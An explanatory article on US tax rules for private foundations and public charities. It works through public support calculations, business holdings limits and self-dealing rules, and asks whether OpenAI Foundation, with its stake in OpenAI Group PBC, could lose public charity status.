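# Private foundation status, business holdings limits and self-dealing rules for nonprofits that own AI companies

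## OpenAI Foundation's stake and the two kinds of charity

United States tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. A public charity typically gets its money from many donors or government grants, while a private foundation typically gets it from one family or company. Neither pays ordinary income tax on most of what it earns. They differ in what they may own and who they may do business with, because private foundations are subject to penalty taxes, enacted in 1969, that mostly do not apply to public charities.

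OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, reports as a public charity. Yet it received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and by the end of 2025 its stake in a single company was worth about $167 billion. Can it remain a public charity with so little in donations and such a large holding, and what would happen if it could not?

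The OpenAI Foundation's tax class depends on the statute, so the word "Foundation" in its name does not show whether it is a private foundation or a public charity. The charity, formerly OpenAI, Inc., took the name in October 2025. Many public charities, including most community foundations, also use the word.

### Private foundation by default

Both kinds of charity are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. To qualify, an organization must pursue purposes the section lists, such as religious, charitable, scientific or educational ones. None of its net earnings may go to private persons with an interest in it, lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it must stay out of election campaigns. Donors can usually deduct their gifts to it. The section does not prohibit a charity from making a profit or owning shares.

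Section 509(a) then divides the field, and it does so by subtraction. Every 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it falls into one of four groups:

- Under section 509(a)(1), some institutions qualify by their nature, among them churches, schools and hospitals. A hospital that lives on a single donor's endowment is still a public charity. The same paragraph also takes in charities of any type that draw a substantial part of their support from government or the general public, such as a food bank with thousands of small donors.
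- Section 509(a)(2) is for charities that live on a mixture of gifts and fees for their charitable work and have only limited investment income. A museum that sells tickets is the usual example.
- Section 509(a)(3) covers supporting organizations, which exist to serve one or more public charities and which their donors may not control. A university's separately incorporated endowment can qualify.
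- Section 509(a)(4) covers organizations that test for public safety, such as a laboratory that checks whether electrical products are safe for consumers.

Section 508(b) presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation until it notifies the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) otherwise, and a charity that relies on public support to avoid that status must keep showing that support on its annual return. Such a charity's status depends on the sources of its income over five years, not directly on the size of its assets, so it can become enormously rich without immediately changing its status.

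A charity that falls outside all four groups keeps its tax exemption and can continue its mission, but it becomes subject to sections 4940 to 4945. These tax investment income and penalize low payouts, imprudent investments and certain kinds of spending. Two of the sections matter most to a charity whose wealth is one block of shares. Section 4941 penalizes self-dealing, meaning transactions between the foundation and its insiders, even on fair terms. Section 4943 penalizes business holdings above a limit, generally 20% of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares. OpenAI Foundation held a 26% stake in OpenAI's for-profit company after the restructuring.

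### What Congress was worried about in 1969

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 created the distinction between the two classes after most of a decade of complaints about family foundations. Representative Wright Patman of Texas began a congressional investigation of them in the early 1960s. In 1965 the Treasury Department sent the Senate Finance Committee its *Report on Private Foundations*. The Treasury thought most foundations behaved well, but it described six problems: deals between foundations and their donors, long delays before money reached charity, foundations' involvement in business, families' use of foundations to keep control of companies, financial dealings with no charitable purpose, and boards that never expanded beyond the donor's circle.

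An invented example shows the problem of family control. Suppose an owner holds all the shares of a manufacturer worth $100 million and gives 60% of them to a foundation that she chairs. She takes a tax deduction, and the shares leave her taxable estate. But she still votes those shares along with her remaining 40%, so she runs the company as before. If the company pays no dividend, the charity receives nothing from its $60 million holding. Only the owner is in a position to demand a dividend on the charity's behalf, and she may well prefer to keep the profits in the business.

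The Treasury also worried that a foundation-owned company could reinvest more of its earnings than its rivals if its main shareholder never pressed for dividends, and that foundation managers with a business to run might neglect grantmaking. It therefore proposed barring foundations from owning 20% or more of any business unrelated to their charitable work. It also proposed a general ban on dealings between foundations and their donors. A 1950 law had allowed such dealings on arm's-length terms, but the Treasury thought the IRS could not enforce that standard case by case. Congress adopted versions of both proposals.

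It left out most public charities, reasoning that a charity that has to ask the public for money every year is already under some public scrutiny.

OpenAI Foundation only partly fits the pattern the Treasury described in 1965. The charity came first and created the company, rather than receiving shares from a founding family that wanted to keep control of a business. But it has a very large holding in one business, and almost all of its board members also direct that business, which is close to what the Treasury had in mind.

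### Disqualified persons

The 1969 rules depend on the definition of a "disqualified person", the statutory term for an insider whose dealings with a private foundation the law restricts. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Section 4946 lists the people and entities it covers, and the two main classes are substantial contributors and foundation managers.

A substantial contributor is a donor whose total gifts, combined with a spouse's, exceed both $5,000 and 2% of all the contributions the organization has received by the end of the year of the gift. If a charity has received $10 million since its founding, a donor who has given more than $200,000 in total is a substantial contributor. The donor keeps this status even if later gifts from other people shrink the donor's share to almost nothing. It ends only if the donor goes ten years without making gifts or holding a management role and the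 old gifts have become insignificant compared with someone else's.

A foundation manager is an officer, director or trustee, or anyone with similar powers. The chair of the board is a manager even if she has never donated. An employee is also a manager for any act within his authority, so an investment officer who can sell the foundation's shares is a manager for those sales.

The definition of a disqualified person also covers the spouse, ancestors, children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren of a substantial contributor or manager, and the spouses of those descendants, but not brothers and sisters. It includes companies in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of the voting power. If a founder's two daughters hold 40% of the votes in a property company, that company is a disqualified person, and a lease between it and the foundation could be self-dealing. Someone who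 owns more than 20% of a company that is a substantial contributor is also a disqualified person.

### From research laboratory to shareholder

The Foundation began as a Delaware non-stock corporation. The state received OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015) on 8 December of that year. A non-stock corporation has no shareholders, so nobody owns the Foundation. In 2016 it applied to the IRS for recognition as a charity. Its plans were different then. According to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, an Associated Press report on that application, it planned to publish its research for free and not to enter joint ventures with for-profit organizations or help develop commercial products. A change of plan does not by itself endanger an exemption. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, told the AP that a charity has to report such changes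 on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

In 2019, OpenAI's board set up a limited partnership in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, with anything above the caps going to the charity. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains that the board had concluded that gifts and grants would never cover the cost of the research. The charity controlled the partnership through a wholly owned company that served as the general partner. The same company managed a second entity further down, in which Microsoft held a minority interest. The charity's control came from the general partner's position and from contracts, and depended little on ownership. Aprill and colleagues could infer from the charity's tax filings only that its interest in the lower entity was 50% or less. Press reports in 2023 put its equity at about 2%.

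The work moved out of the charity along with the money. WTOP News reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. The nonprofit was now a small organization with a great deal of formal power and hardly any income.

The recapitalization of 28 October 2025 replaced the capped partnership with OpenAI Group PBC (the Company). The Company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for ordinary shares, a right to more shares later, and the governance stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Company at closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board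 chair Bret Taylor put the value of the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion.

Whether that price was fair is disputed. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that no independent appraiser confirmed it, and they think a court or regulator could still order the Company to hand over more equity. OpenAI answers that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board. Both claims can be true, since advice to a board is not an outside appraisal. California's agreement not to object does not settle the dispute, because the Attorney General relied on OpenAI's information and on its representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the charity.

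### Who elects and removes the Company's directors

The Foundation's power over the Company comes from its Class N stock, which nobody else holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Company's directors as long as it keeps this stock, and the power to remove them. The Delaware Attorney General, whose conditions appear in Delaware News (2025), secured the same commitment. In both texts, the word "sole" applies only to the power to appoint directors.

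The reason is in the Company's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites Article V, paragraph 3, under which shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

In practice, this provision gives investors little power. On the October 2025 percentages, and if every share carries one vote, holders other than the Foundation have 74% of the votes. They would need nine-tenths of those votes to reach two-thirds of the total, which they could not do without Microsoft. The Foundation would also replace any director they removed. The critics are still right that the provision gives investors some leverage against a director they consider too attentive to the mission.

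The certificate also protects the Class N stock. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, which quotes the certificate, the Company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N stock, or create other stock with a vote on directors (except certain Class B shares). Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. A committee of that board, the Safety and Security Committee, can separately order the Company to hold back an AI model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice.

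The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, with no outside vote. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, class these directors as "fully insulated" because investors cannot dismiss them. The power to remove some Company directors does not change this, because it does not extend to the Foundation board that appoints them. At Anthropic, by contrast, a supermajority of stockholders can dismiss the people in the comparable role.

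That board, however, has nearly the same members as the Company's. In mid-2026, OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven of them also sat on the Company's board, and the eighth, Kolter, attended it as a non-voting observer. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that David Vélez and Robin Vince had also joined both boards by September, which would make the overlap nine out of ten. Both men run companies that are OpenAI customers. The California memorandum requires the Foundation to have a second director who serves only on its board within a year of the recapitalization, by late October 2026. As of September, OpenAI had not designated one.

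The Foundation has strong formal control over the Company, but its independence from the Company is much less certain. Under the 1969 rules, independence would matter as much as control. If the Foundation were a private foundation, all its directors, including those whose main job is to direct the Company, would be foundation managers and therefore disqualified persons.

The Foundation's Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake, and Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell all of those shares and still choose the Company's board. This is a considerable advantage for a charity that might one day have to reduce its holding, at least if only the ordinary shares count under the law.

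### What the stake is worth

*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 1 December 2026 on the figures in the Foundation's first tax return since the recapitalization. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in Company equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in Company shares. That made it the largest charity in the country by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the two biggest private foundations, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

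The $167 billion combines existing shares with more speculative rights to future ones. If the existing shares still amounted to 26% of the Company at the end of the year, their reported value implies that the whole Company was worth about $539 billion, up from $500 billion at closing. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same return, calls the rights warrants, which fits OpenAI's description of a contract that yields more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the closing valuation would make the Company worth $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. About 16% of the Foundation's reported interest is therefore an estimate of what the chance of receiving these additional shares is worth, and the 26% stake does not include them.

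The Foundation's charitable spending in 2025 was tiny compared with these sums, at about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations. It has since grown quickly. 凤凰网 reports that by early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

The stake has also grown in value, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation's current percentage is less certain. OpenAI gives the 26% figure only as of the closing. Critics still used it in July 2026, but any sale of new shares to investors lowers the percentage unless the Foundation buys its portion. For example, if new investors bought shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged Company, 26% would become 23.4%.

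A public offering would have the same effect if the Company sold new shares. OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork by July 2026, at a possible valuation of up to $1 trillion according to Aguilar and Bracy. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that pointed to a listing in 2027 or sooner. Dilution alone would take some time to reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to the 20% line in section 4943, because the Company would have to increase its share count by 30% while the Foundation neither bought nor sold shares.

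## How the public support tests are computed

A charity that relies on public support to avoid private foundation status needs to pass only one of two tests. The test in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi), which section 509(a)(1) adopts by reference, suits charities funded mainly by gifts and grants. The test in section 509(a)(2) also counts fees for charitable work. The charity does the calculation itself on Schedule A, which it files with its annual return.

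### The section 170 test

The charity first adds up its total support for the current tax year and the four years before it. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), total support includes:

- gifts, grants, and membership dues that people pay to support the charity rather than to buy something from it
- taxes that a government levies for the charity's benefit, and services or space that a government gives it free
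- gross income from interest, dividends, rents and royalties
- net income from businesses unrelated to its charitable work

This total excludes fees for charitable work, such as museum admissions, and the value of donated services, such as a law firm's free advice.

In final regulations, the IRS (2011) set the period for measuring public support at five years. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a legal-aid guide, explains that a charity whose public support falls below the threshold in a single year keeps its status if the five-year total is still high enough.

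The charity then works out how much of its total support is public. Money from governments and other publicly supported charities counts in full. Money from a church, school or hospital also counts in full, but only if that organization could pass the section 170 test itself. Gifts from any other donor, including a company or private foundation, count only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the five years. The charity must treat a donor, the donor's close family and any company in which they own more than a set share as one person, so a couple shares a single cap.

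The IRS instructions include a worked example in which 2% of total support is $12,000, so total support is $600,000. Six donors gave more than $12,000, which is the most that can count as public support from each of them. One of the six, a foundation, gave $80,000, so $12,000 counts as public support and $68,000 does not. The excess from all six donors is $127,000. This amount is excluded from the numerator but included in the denominator, so a large gift can lower a charity's public support percentage.

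Finally, the charity divides public support by total support and passes if the result is at least 33 1/3%. A charity with only private donors therefore needs at least 17 of them, because 16 donors at the cap would supply only 32%.

### The 10% fallback

A charity that falls short of one third can still pass the section 170 test if at least 10% of its support is public and the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. The charity has to explain on Schedule A whether it runs a continuous and genuine program of raising money from the public, governments or other public charities. The IRS also tells it to describe:

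- where its support comes from
- whether its board represents the broad interests of the public
- whether it regularly provides services or facilities directly to the public
- if it has members, whether it sets dues low enough for a wide range of people to join

There is no formula for weighing these facts. A charity with 30% public support that holds a yearly appeal and has local officials and teachers on its board would have a strong case. A charity with 11% that never asks the public for money, and whose board consists of its main donor's family and employees, would have a weak one. The charity makes its case in its return and needs no advance approval, so the IRS may not examine a doubtful claim until it audits the charity.

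### The section 509(a)(2) test

The section 170 test does not count fees from tickets or services as support, so it works badly for a charity that earns most of its money from them. A charity that gets almost all its income from such fees, with only insignificant public gifts, cannot pass. Section 509(a)(2) does count these fees as support. Charities that earn them include museums and, according to a manual from the IRS (1999), zoos and organizations that charge for educational services or materials.

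A charity must pass both parts of the section 509(a)(2) test over the same five-year period. More than one third of its support must come from gifts, grants, membership fees and receipts from its charitable work. No more than one third may come from gross investment income plus after-tax profit from unrelated businesses it acquired after June 1975. Public support of exactly one third is enough under section 170 but not under section 509(a)(2).

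Section 509(a)(2) has no 2% cap on gifts, but it excludes money from disqualified persons from the public share. A donor's gifts therefore count in full until the donor becomes a substantial contributor, and then not at all. The Treasury regulation, *§ 1.509(a)-3 Broadly, publicly supported organizations*, explains that the test is meant to keep such charities responsive to the general public rather than to a few donors.

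Under a separate cap, receipts from any one customer or government bureau count as public support each year only up to $5,000 or 1% of the charity's support for that year, whichever is greater. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity has $100,000 of support, including $25,000 from each of two government bureaus that pay it for services. Only $5,000 from each bureau counts. Together with $20,000 from the general public, this gives the charity $30,000 of public support, or 30%, which would be too low if the other years looked the same. A charity with thousands of small customers can therefore pass the test more easily than one with two or three big ones.

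Government grants count in full, but government purchases are subject to the cap, so each payment must be classified as one or the other. Under § 1.509(a)-3, the classification depends on who mainly benefits, whatever the contract is called. If a government pays a research charity to develop an electronic device that the government wants for its space equipment, the payment is a purchase. If it gives a medical charity $25,000 for cancer research, the payment is a grant, because the work mainly benefits the public.

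A donor cannot avoid these limits by sending the money through a public charity. If she earmarks a gift for a particular recipient, the recipient must treat it as coming from her. The same rule applies to the 2% cap in the section 170 test.

### What the fractions leave out

Neither test counts the value of what a charity owns, including any growth in the value of its shares. Section 509(d), which defines support, also excludes the gain when the charity sells those shares. The shares affect the fractions only if someone donates them or if they pay dividends.

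Donated shares count toward total support at their market value on the date of the gift. Suppose a founder gives a charity shares worth $1 million, and they are worth $1 billion ten years later. The charity counts $1 million as support in the year of the gift and never counts the $999 million increase. The $1 million drops out of the window after five years.

A charity that owns $500 million of shares that pay no dividend, and that receives $60 each from 1,000 people over five years, would have total support of $60,000. All of it would be public, so the charity would score 100% even though it hardly needs its donors. But because the total is so small, a little investment income would lower the percentage sharply. If the charity also kept $1 million in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $200,000 over the five years, and its public support would fall to 23%.

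Charities can also leave out "unusual grants," the regulations' term for large gifts or bequests, generally from disinterested people, that meet three conditions: the charity's public support attracted the gift, its size was unusual or unexpected, and it is large enough to endanger the charity's status. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Public Support Tests* explains that charities can exclude such gifts from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, under both the one-third test and the 10% fallback.

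In one example in § 1.509(a)-3, a scholarship charity gets $168,000 of its $500,000 in five-year support from the public, or 33.6%. An elderly widow with no other connection to the charity then leaves it $50,000. Counting the bequest would lower its public share to 30.5%, and it would fail the test because of a gift that came with no influence over it. The regulation lets the charity exclude the bequest.

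In the same set of examples, two founders give shares in their own companies, and the charities cannot exclude the gifts. One founder, who helped create a children's sports charity, gives it 49% of his common stock in a company, and the gift makes up 90% of the charity's support that year. The other gives an educational charity $750,000 of nonvoting stock in a closely held company, which the charity cannot exclude because the donor sits on its board and the shares are hard to sell. A founder's involvement does not always rule out the exclusion. A new ballet company can exclude $500,000 in cash from a founder's private foundation, even though he is one of its nine board members, because he does not control the ballet company.

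A charity that expects an unusual grant can ask the IRS for a ruling beforehand. Investment income never qualifies as an unusual grant, however large or unexpected, so a one-time special dividend counts in full.

### One charity under both tests

Over five years, a hypothetical science museum receives $3 million in small gifts, $1 million in government grants, $4 million in admission fees from the public, and $2 million in interest and dividends. None of its donors exceeds the 2% cap or is a disqualified person. The museum also owns $500 million of shares in a technology company that has never paid a dividend.

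The section 170 test excludes the admission fees, so total support is $6 million, of which gifts and grants make up $4 million, or 66.7%. Section 509(a)(2) counts the fees, which brings total support to $10 million. Gifts, grants and fees make up 80% of that, and investment income makes up 20%. The museum passes both tests easily, and neither calculation includes the $500 million.

The table shows what happens if one thing changes and everything else stays the same.

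| Change during the five years | Section 170: public share (at least 33 1/3%) | Section 509(a)(2): gifts and fees (more than 33 1/3%) | Section 509(a)(2): investment income (at most 33 1/3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 80% | 20% |
| One donor gives $8 million | 30.6% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| The company pays the museum a $10 million dividend | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| The museum sells $100 million of its shares | 66.7% | 80% | 20% |

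The $8 million gift raises total support under section 170 to $14 million, so the cap becomes $280,000, and only that much of the gift counts as public support. The museum's public support falls below one third of the total. The museum still passes under section 509(a)(2). None of the gift counts as public support under that test, assuming it makes the donor a substantial contributor, but the admission fees do count and are enough for the museum to pass. If the gift qualifies as an unusual grant, the museum can exclude it from the calculation, and its public support returns to 66.7%.

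The dividend hurts the museum more, although it is only 2% of the value of the shares. It pushes the museum below one third under section 170 and well above the limit on investment income under section 509(a)(2), so the museum could rely only on the 10% facts-and-circumstances fallback. The museum would fail the section 509(a)(2) test with any dividend over $2 million, and the section 170 one-third test with any over $6 million. A dividend over $34 million would put it below 10%, and it could no longer use the fallback.

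The share sale does not immediately change the fractions, even if nearly all of the $100 million is profit. They will also stay the same if the museum spends the money on exhibits or grants. If it instead buys bonds that pay 4%, it will earn $20 million over the next five years, and its public share under section 170 will fall to 15.4% if its other income stays the same. Diversifying is often sensible for a charity with one large holding, but the charity can lose its public charity status if it replaces shares that paid no dividends with investments that pay income.

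### When a failing charity changes class

A charity that passes either test for one year is a public charity for that year and the next, so it loses the status only after failing two years in a row. On the IRS's Schedule A, a charity that misses the threshold for 2025 still counts as publicly supported that year if its 2024 percentage was high enough.

A charity that fails one test can also switch to the other, or to any other exception from private foundation status, if it qualifies. It does this by checking a different box on Schedule A and does not need permission. The IRS does not update its records from that box, so a charity that wants them to match has to apply for a new determination letter and pay a fee.

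If nothing else fits, the change comes in two stages. Suppose the museum passes for 2025 and receives its $10 million dividend in 2026, and suppose the facts do not support the 10% fallback:

- For 2026 it fails both tests, but it is still a public charity because it passed for 2025.
- For 2027 the dividend is still in the five-year window, and it fails again. Under § 1.509(a)-3, it becomes a private foundation on 1 January 2027, but only for limited purposes. It must file a private foundation's return, Form 990-PF, and pay the section 4940 tax on investment income. It may also owe a tax on ending its private foundation status, if that tax applies.
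- From 1 January 2028 it is a private foundation for all purposes, and the rules on self-dealing and business holdings apply to it for the first time.

The museum has until the end of 2027 to prevent this. With the dividend in the window, another $2 million from small donors would bring its public share back to exactly one third under section 170, if its other figures stayed the same. Raising that much would take serious effort for a museum that normally gets $3 million in small gifts over five years, but the museum would not have to sell any shares.

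A new charity is publicly supported during its first five tax years if it can reasonably expect to attract enough public money, even if the money does not come. For its sixth year, it can pass the test using its support from either years one through five or years two through six. If it fails over both periods, it becomes a private foundation for limited purposes at the start of the sixth year and for all purposes at the start of the seventh.

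Donors can generally rely on the charity's determination letter until the IRS publishes a notice that its status has changed. A gift to the museum in early 2028 therefore does not lose the tax treatment of a gift to a public charity merely because the museum failed its tests. A donor who caused the failure, or knew about it, cannot rely on the letter.

To regain public charity status under section 507, a charity that has become a private foundation generally has to notify the IRS and then operate as a public charity for 60 months. Passing a public support test in a later year is generally not enough by itself.

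## Whether OpenAI Foundation could fail the tests

OpenAI Foundation passed the section 170 test for 2024 with a public support fraction of 86.75%, well above the required 33 1/3%. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* reports public support of $7,693,730 and total support of $8,868,826. Sam Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization, but the figures stop at the end of 2024. The Foundation left the section 509(a)(2) part of Schedule A blank.

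| Year | Gifts and grants | Interest and similar income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

Almost all of the public support arrived in 2020 and 2023. Gifts in the other three years came to $9,110 altogether.

The fraction was higher a year earlier, at 98.78%, because the five-year window still included 2019. The Foundation had at least $488,258 of investment income in that window, which ended in 2023, and this made up at most 1.22% of total support. Total support was therefore at least $40 million, of which about $32 million or more came in 2019. After 2019 dropped out of the window, about $1.2 million of investment income over five years was enough to lower the fraction to 86.75%.

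### Who gave the money in 2023

The Foundation deducted nothing under the 2% cap, which was about $177,000 per donor for 2020 to 2024. The $5.02 million from 2023 could count in full if it came from at least 29 unrelated private donors, from governments or from publicly supported charities. A grant from a donor-advised fund could also qualify, because the donor gives the money to a public charity and then recommends where it should go, and under current practice the charity usually counts as the source.

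OpenAI's 2024 return omits the donors' names, which tax law lets a public charity leave out of the copy it makes public. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the Foundation was right to deduct nothing.

If a single private donor had given the whole $5.02 million, only $177,000 would count as public support, and the fraction for 2024 would be 32.1%, just under one third. The Foundation would still have been a public charity in 2024 because it passed for 2023. But the 2020 gifts leave the window in 2025, and the fraction would drop to about 2%, before counting any 2025 income.

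Nothing in the return suggests that this happened. An outside accounting firm prepared it, and Altman signed it under penalty of perjury. Still, the Foundation's large margin in 2024 depends on how it classified money from donors whom the public cannot identify.

### What the recapitalization did to the fraction

Slashdot and 凤凰网 report the value of the Foundation's assets and the size of its grants from its 2025 return, but not its Schedule A, how it recorded the new shares, or where it got the money for its grants. Readers therefore cannot determine its 2025 public support fraction from this coverage.

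The shares are by far the largest item. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University quoted by WTOP News, cautioned that tax forms were not well suited to capturing OpenAI's activities. For example, the Foundation's balance sheet at the end of 2024 reported total assets of $14.7 million, nearly all cash, and no investments in securities. A year later it reported $140.2 billion of Company equity.

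A charity can record such an increase on Form 990 as revenue, which includes both gifts and gains on sales, or separately as an unrealized gain or another change in net assets. The choice does not determine the tax treatment, but it would show how the Foundation and its accountants understood the transaction.

If the shares were a gift from the Company, the Foundation would fail badly. The Company is one donor, so a $130 billion gift would count as public support only up to 2% of total support, and the Foundation's public support fraction would be about 2%. The gift would stay in the measurement period until the 2029 return. The Foundation could hardly exclude it as an unusual grant, because a company it controls is not a disinterested donor.

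The transaction is more naturally read as an exchange than as a gift, since the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps in return for the shares. Gain on such an exchange is not support. If critics are right that the price was too low, this reading is stronger, because the Foundation gave up more than it received and the other investors gained at its expense. The $26.8 billion of rights to further shares came from the same bargain, so the same reasoning should cover them.

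### Where the grant money came from

The source of the Foundation's cash is harder to determine. In 2024 it paid $7.6 million in grants, largely from savings, and its cash fell from $20.7 million to $14.1 million. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), the Foundation announced grants to 208 organizations in December 2025. The $40.5 million total was almost three times the cash it had held in January. At least $26 million therefore came from another source, unless the Foundation had not yet paid all the grants by the end of the year.

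The Foundation needed far more cash in 2026, when it paid out several hundred million dollars. It had already committed to spend $25 billion, with no time frame, and in March it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, WTOP News reported.

If the Foundation raised this cash by selling shares or borrowing, none of it counts as support. If the Company gave it the money, most of the gift would count only in the denominator. For example, if the Company gave $300 million in 2026 and the Foundation received no other support in 2025 or 2026, its fraction for 2026 would be below 4%. How the Foundation funded its grants may therefore matter more to its status than the $167 billion it holds.

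### Four hypothetical events

The 2025 calculation starts with the figures for 2021 to 2024. Over those four years, public support was $5.03 million and total support was $6.11 million. Each row of the table adds one hypothetical event in 2025 and assumes that the Foundation had no other support that year and that the 2023 money still counts in full.

| Event in 2025 | Public support | Total support | Fraction |
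|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.03 million | $6.11 million | 82.4% |
| The Foundation sells $1 billion of Company shares | $5.03 million | $6.11 million | 82.4% |
| The Foundation receives a $1 billion dividend from the Company | $5.03 million | $1,006.11 million | 0.5% |
| The Foundation earns $40 million of interest on sale proceeds | $5.03 million | $46.11 million | 10.9% |
| The Company gives the Foundation $50 million | $6.15 million | $56.11 million | 11.0% |

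The dividend lowers the Foundation's public support percentage the most, and a far smaller one would be enough to fail the one-third test. The Foundation would fail that test with about $9 million of extra investment income, and would drop below the 10% needed for the facts-and-circumstances fallback with about $44 million. If it owns 26% of the Company, it would receive $9 million from a total dividend of about $35 million, which is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions.

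The Foundation has some protection because it appoints the directors who decide on dividends, and companies still raising money from investors rarely pay them. The Company could also buy shares back from the Foundation. If the Foundation's percentage of the Company fell enough, tax law would usually treat the payment as proceeds from selling the shares, and the money would stay out of the fraction.

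The interest example is more likely, since $40 million is one year's interest at 4% on $1 billion. That rate is realistic because in 2024 the Foundation's investment income was about 3.9% of the average of its opening and closing cash, even though it listed the cash on the line for accounts that pay no interest. At 4%, it could hold about $225 million for a year before its fraction fell below one third. To give away billions without failing the one-third test, it would have to sell shares shortly before paying each grant or give recipients the shares themselves.

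The gift's size, $50 million, is also realistic. In his statement, Taylor mentions a People-First AI Fund of exactly that size but does not identify the Company as its source. Only about $1.1 million of such a gift from the Company would count as public support. The IRS might also question whether the payment was a gift, since the Foundation owns shares in the Company. If it were a dividend, none of it would count as public support, and the fraction would be 9.0% instead of 11.0%. The lower figure is below the 10% floor, so the Foundation could not use the fallback.

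### When the 2023 money leaves the window

The calculation for 2023 to 2027 is the last to include the $5.02 million. The calculation for 2024 to 2028 starts with $4,433 in gifts and $686,838 in investment income from 2024, a public support fraction of 0.6%. The Foundation will fail for 2028 unless it receives new public support before then.

The OpenAI Foundation has $167 billion, but it might need only a small amount in new gifts to remain publicly supported. If it had no more investment income through 2028, about $339,000 in gifts would bring public support back to one third of its total support, and 17 unrelated people could supply that by giving $20,000 each.

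But every extra dollar of investment income raises the amount of public support the Foundation needs by 50 cents. If it earned $60 million of interest between 2025 and 2028, it would need about $30 million of public support. It received less than $8 million in gifts between 2020 and 2024.

If the Foundation passed for 2027 and failed for 2028 and 2029, it would become a private foundation for limited purposes on 1 January 2029. The rules on self-dealing and business holdings would apply from 1 January 2030. The result for 2024 protects the Foundation through the end of 2025, but if it failed for both 2025 and 2026, those rules would apply from 1 January 2027.

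### Whether the Foundation is still a public charity

Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar in residence at UCLA, concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. She was responding to commentators who speculated, after the recapitalization and name change, that it had become a private foundation. UCLA's summary of the paper gives her conclusion but not her reasoning, and does not name the commentators. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* also describes the Foundation as a public charity despite its name, as does a New York Times report quoted on Slashdot.

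The statute and the 2024 return strongly support Aprill's conclusion for October 2025, when the recapitalization closed. Neither the new name nor the new shares changed where the Foundation's support came from, which is what the tests measure. Because the Foundation passed for 2024, it was a public charity for all of 2025, even if it received a large amount of income that counts against it under the tests in the last two months of the year. Anyone arguing that its status changed at the closing would have to show that the 2024 calculation was wrong, and probably also that the Foundation could not use the 10% fallback.

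The commentators have a better argument about the purpose of the law. When Congress wrote the private foundation rules, it exempted charities that must keep asking the public for money. The Foundation raised $4,433 in 2024 and now has enough wealth to operate for decades without donations. It looks much more like the foundations Congress regulated in 1969 than like a charity that depends on public donations, such as a food bank.

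Yet Congress wrote the distinction as a calculation and expressly excluded capital gains from support. A court would find it hard to count them just because excluding them seems odd. The objection is a good reason to change the statute, but it does little to show that the Foundation's classification has already changed.

The position for 2026 is less certain. The Foundation remains a public charity for all of that year if it passes the tests for either 2025 or 2026. It probably passes if it correctly treated the new shares as an exchange, sold or borrowed against shares to pay its grants, and kept little cash in interest-bearing accounts. It may fail if the Company paid for the grants. Aprill's conclusion could therefore be right about the recapitalization but no longer hold within a year or two, even if the Foundation's structure does not change again.

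### How the Foundation could repair a failing fraction

The simplest fix is to raise more public support. To get back to one third, the Foundation would need another $15.5 million after the $40 million of interest shown in the table, about $18.3 million after the $50 million gift from the Company, and about $496 million after the $1 billion dividend.

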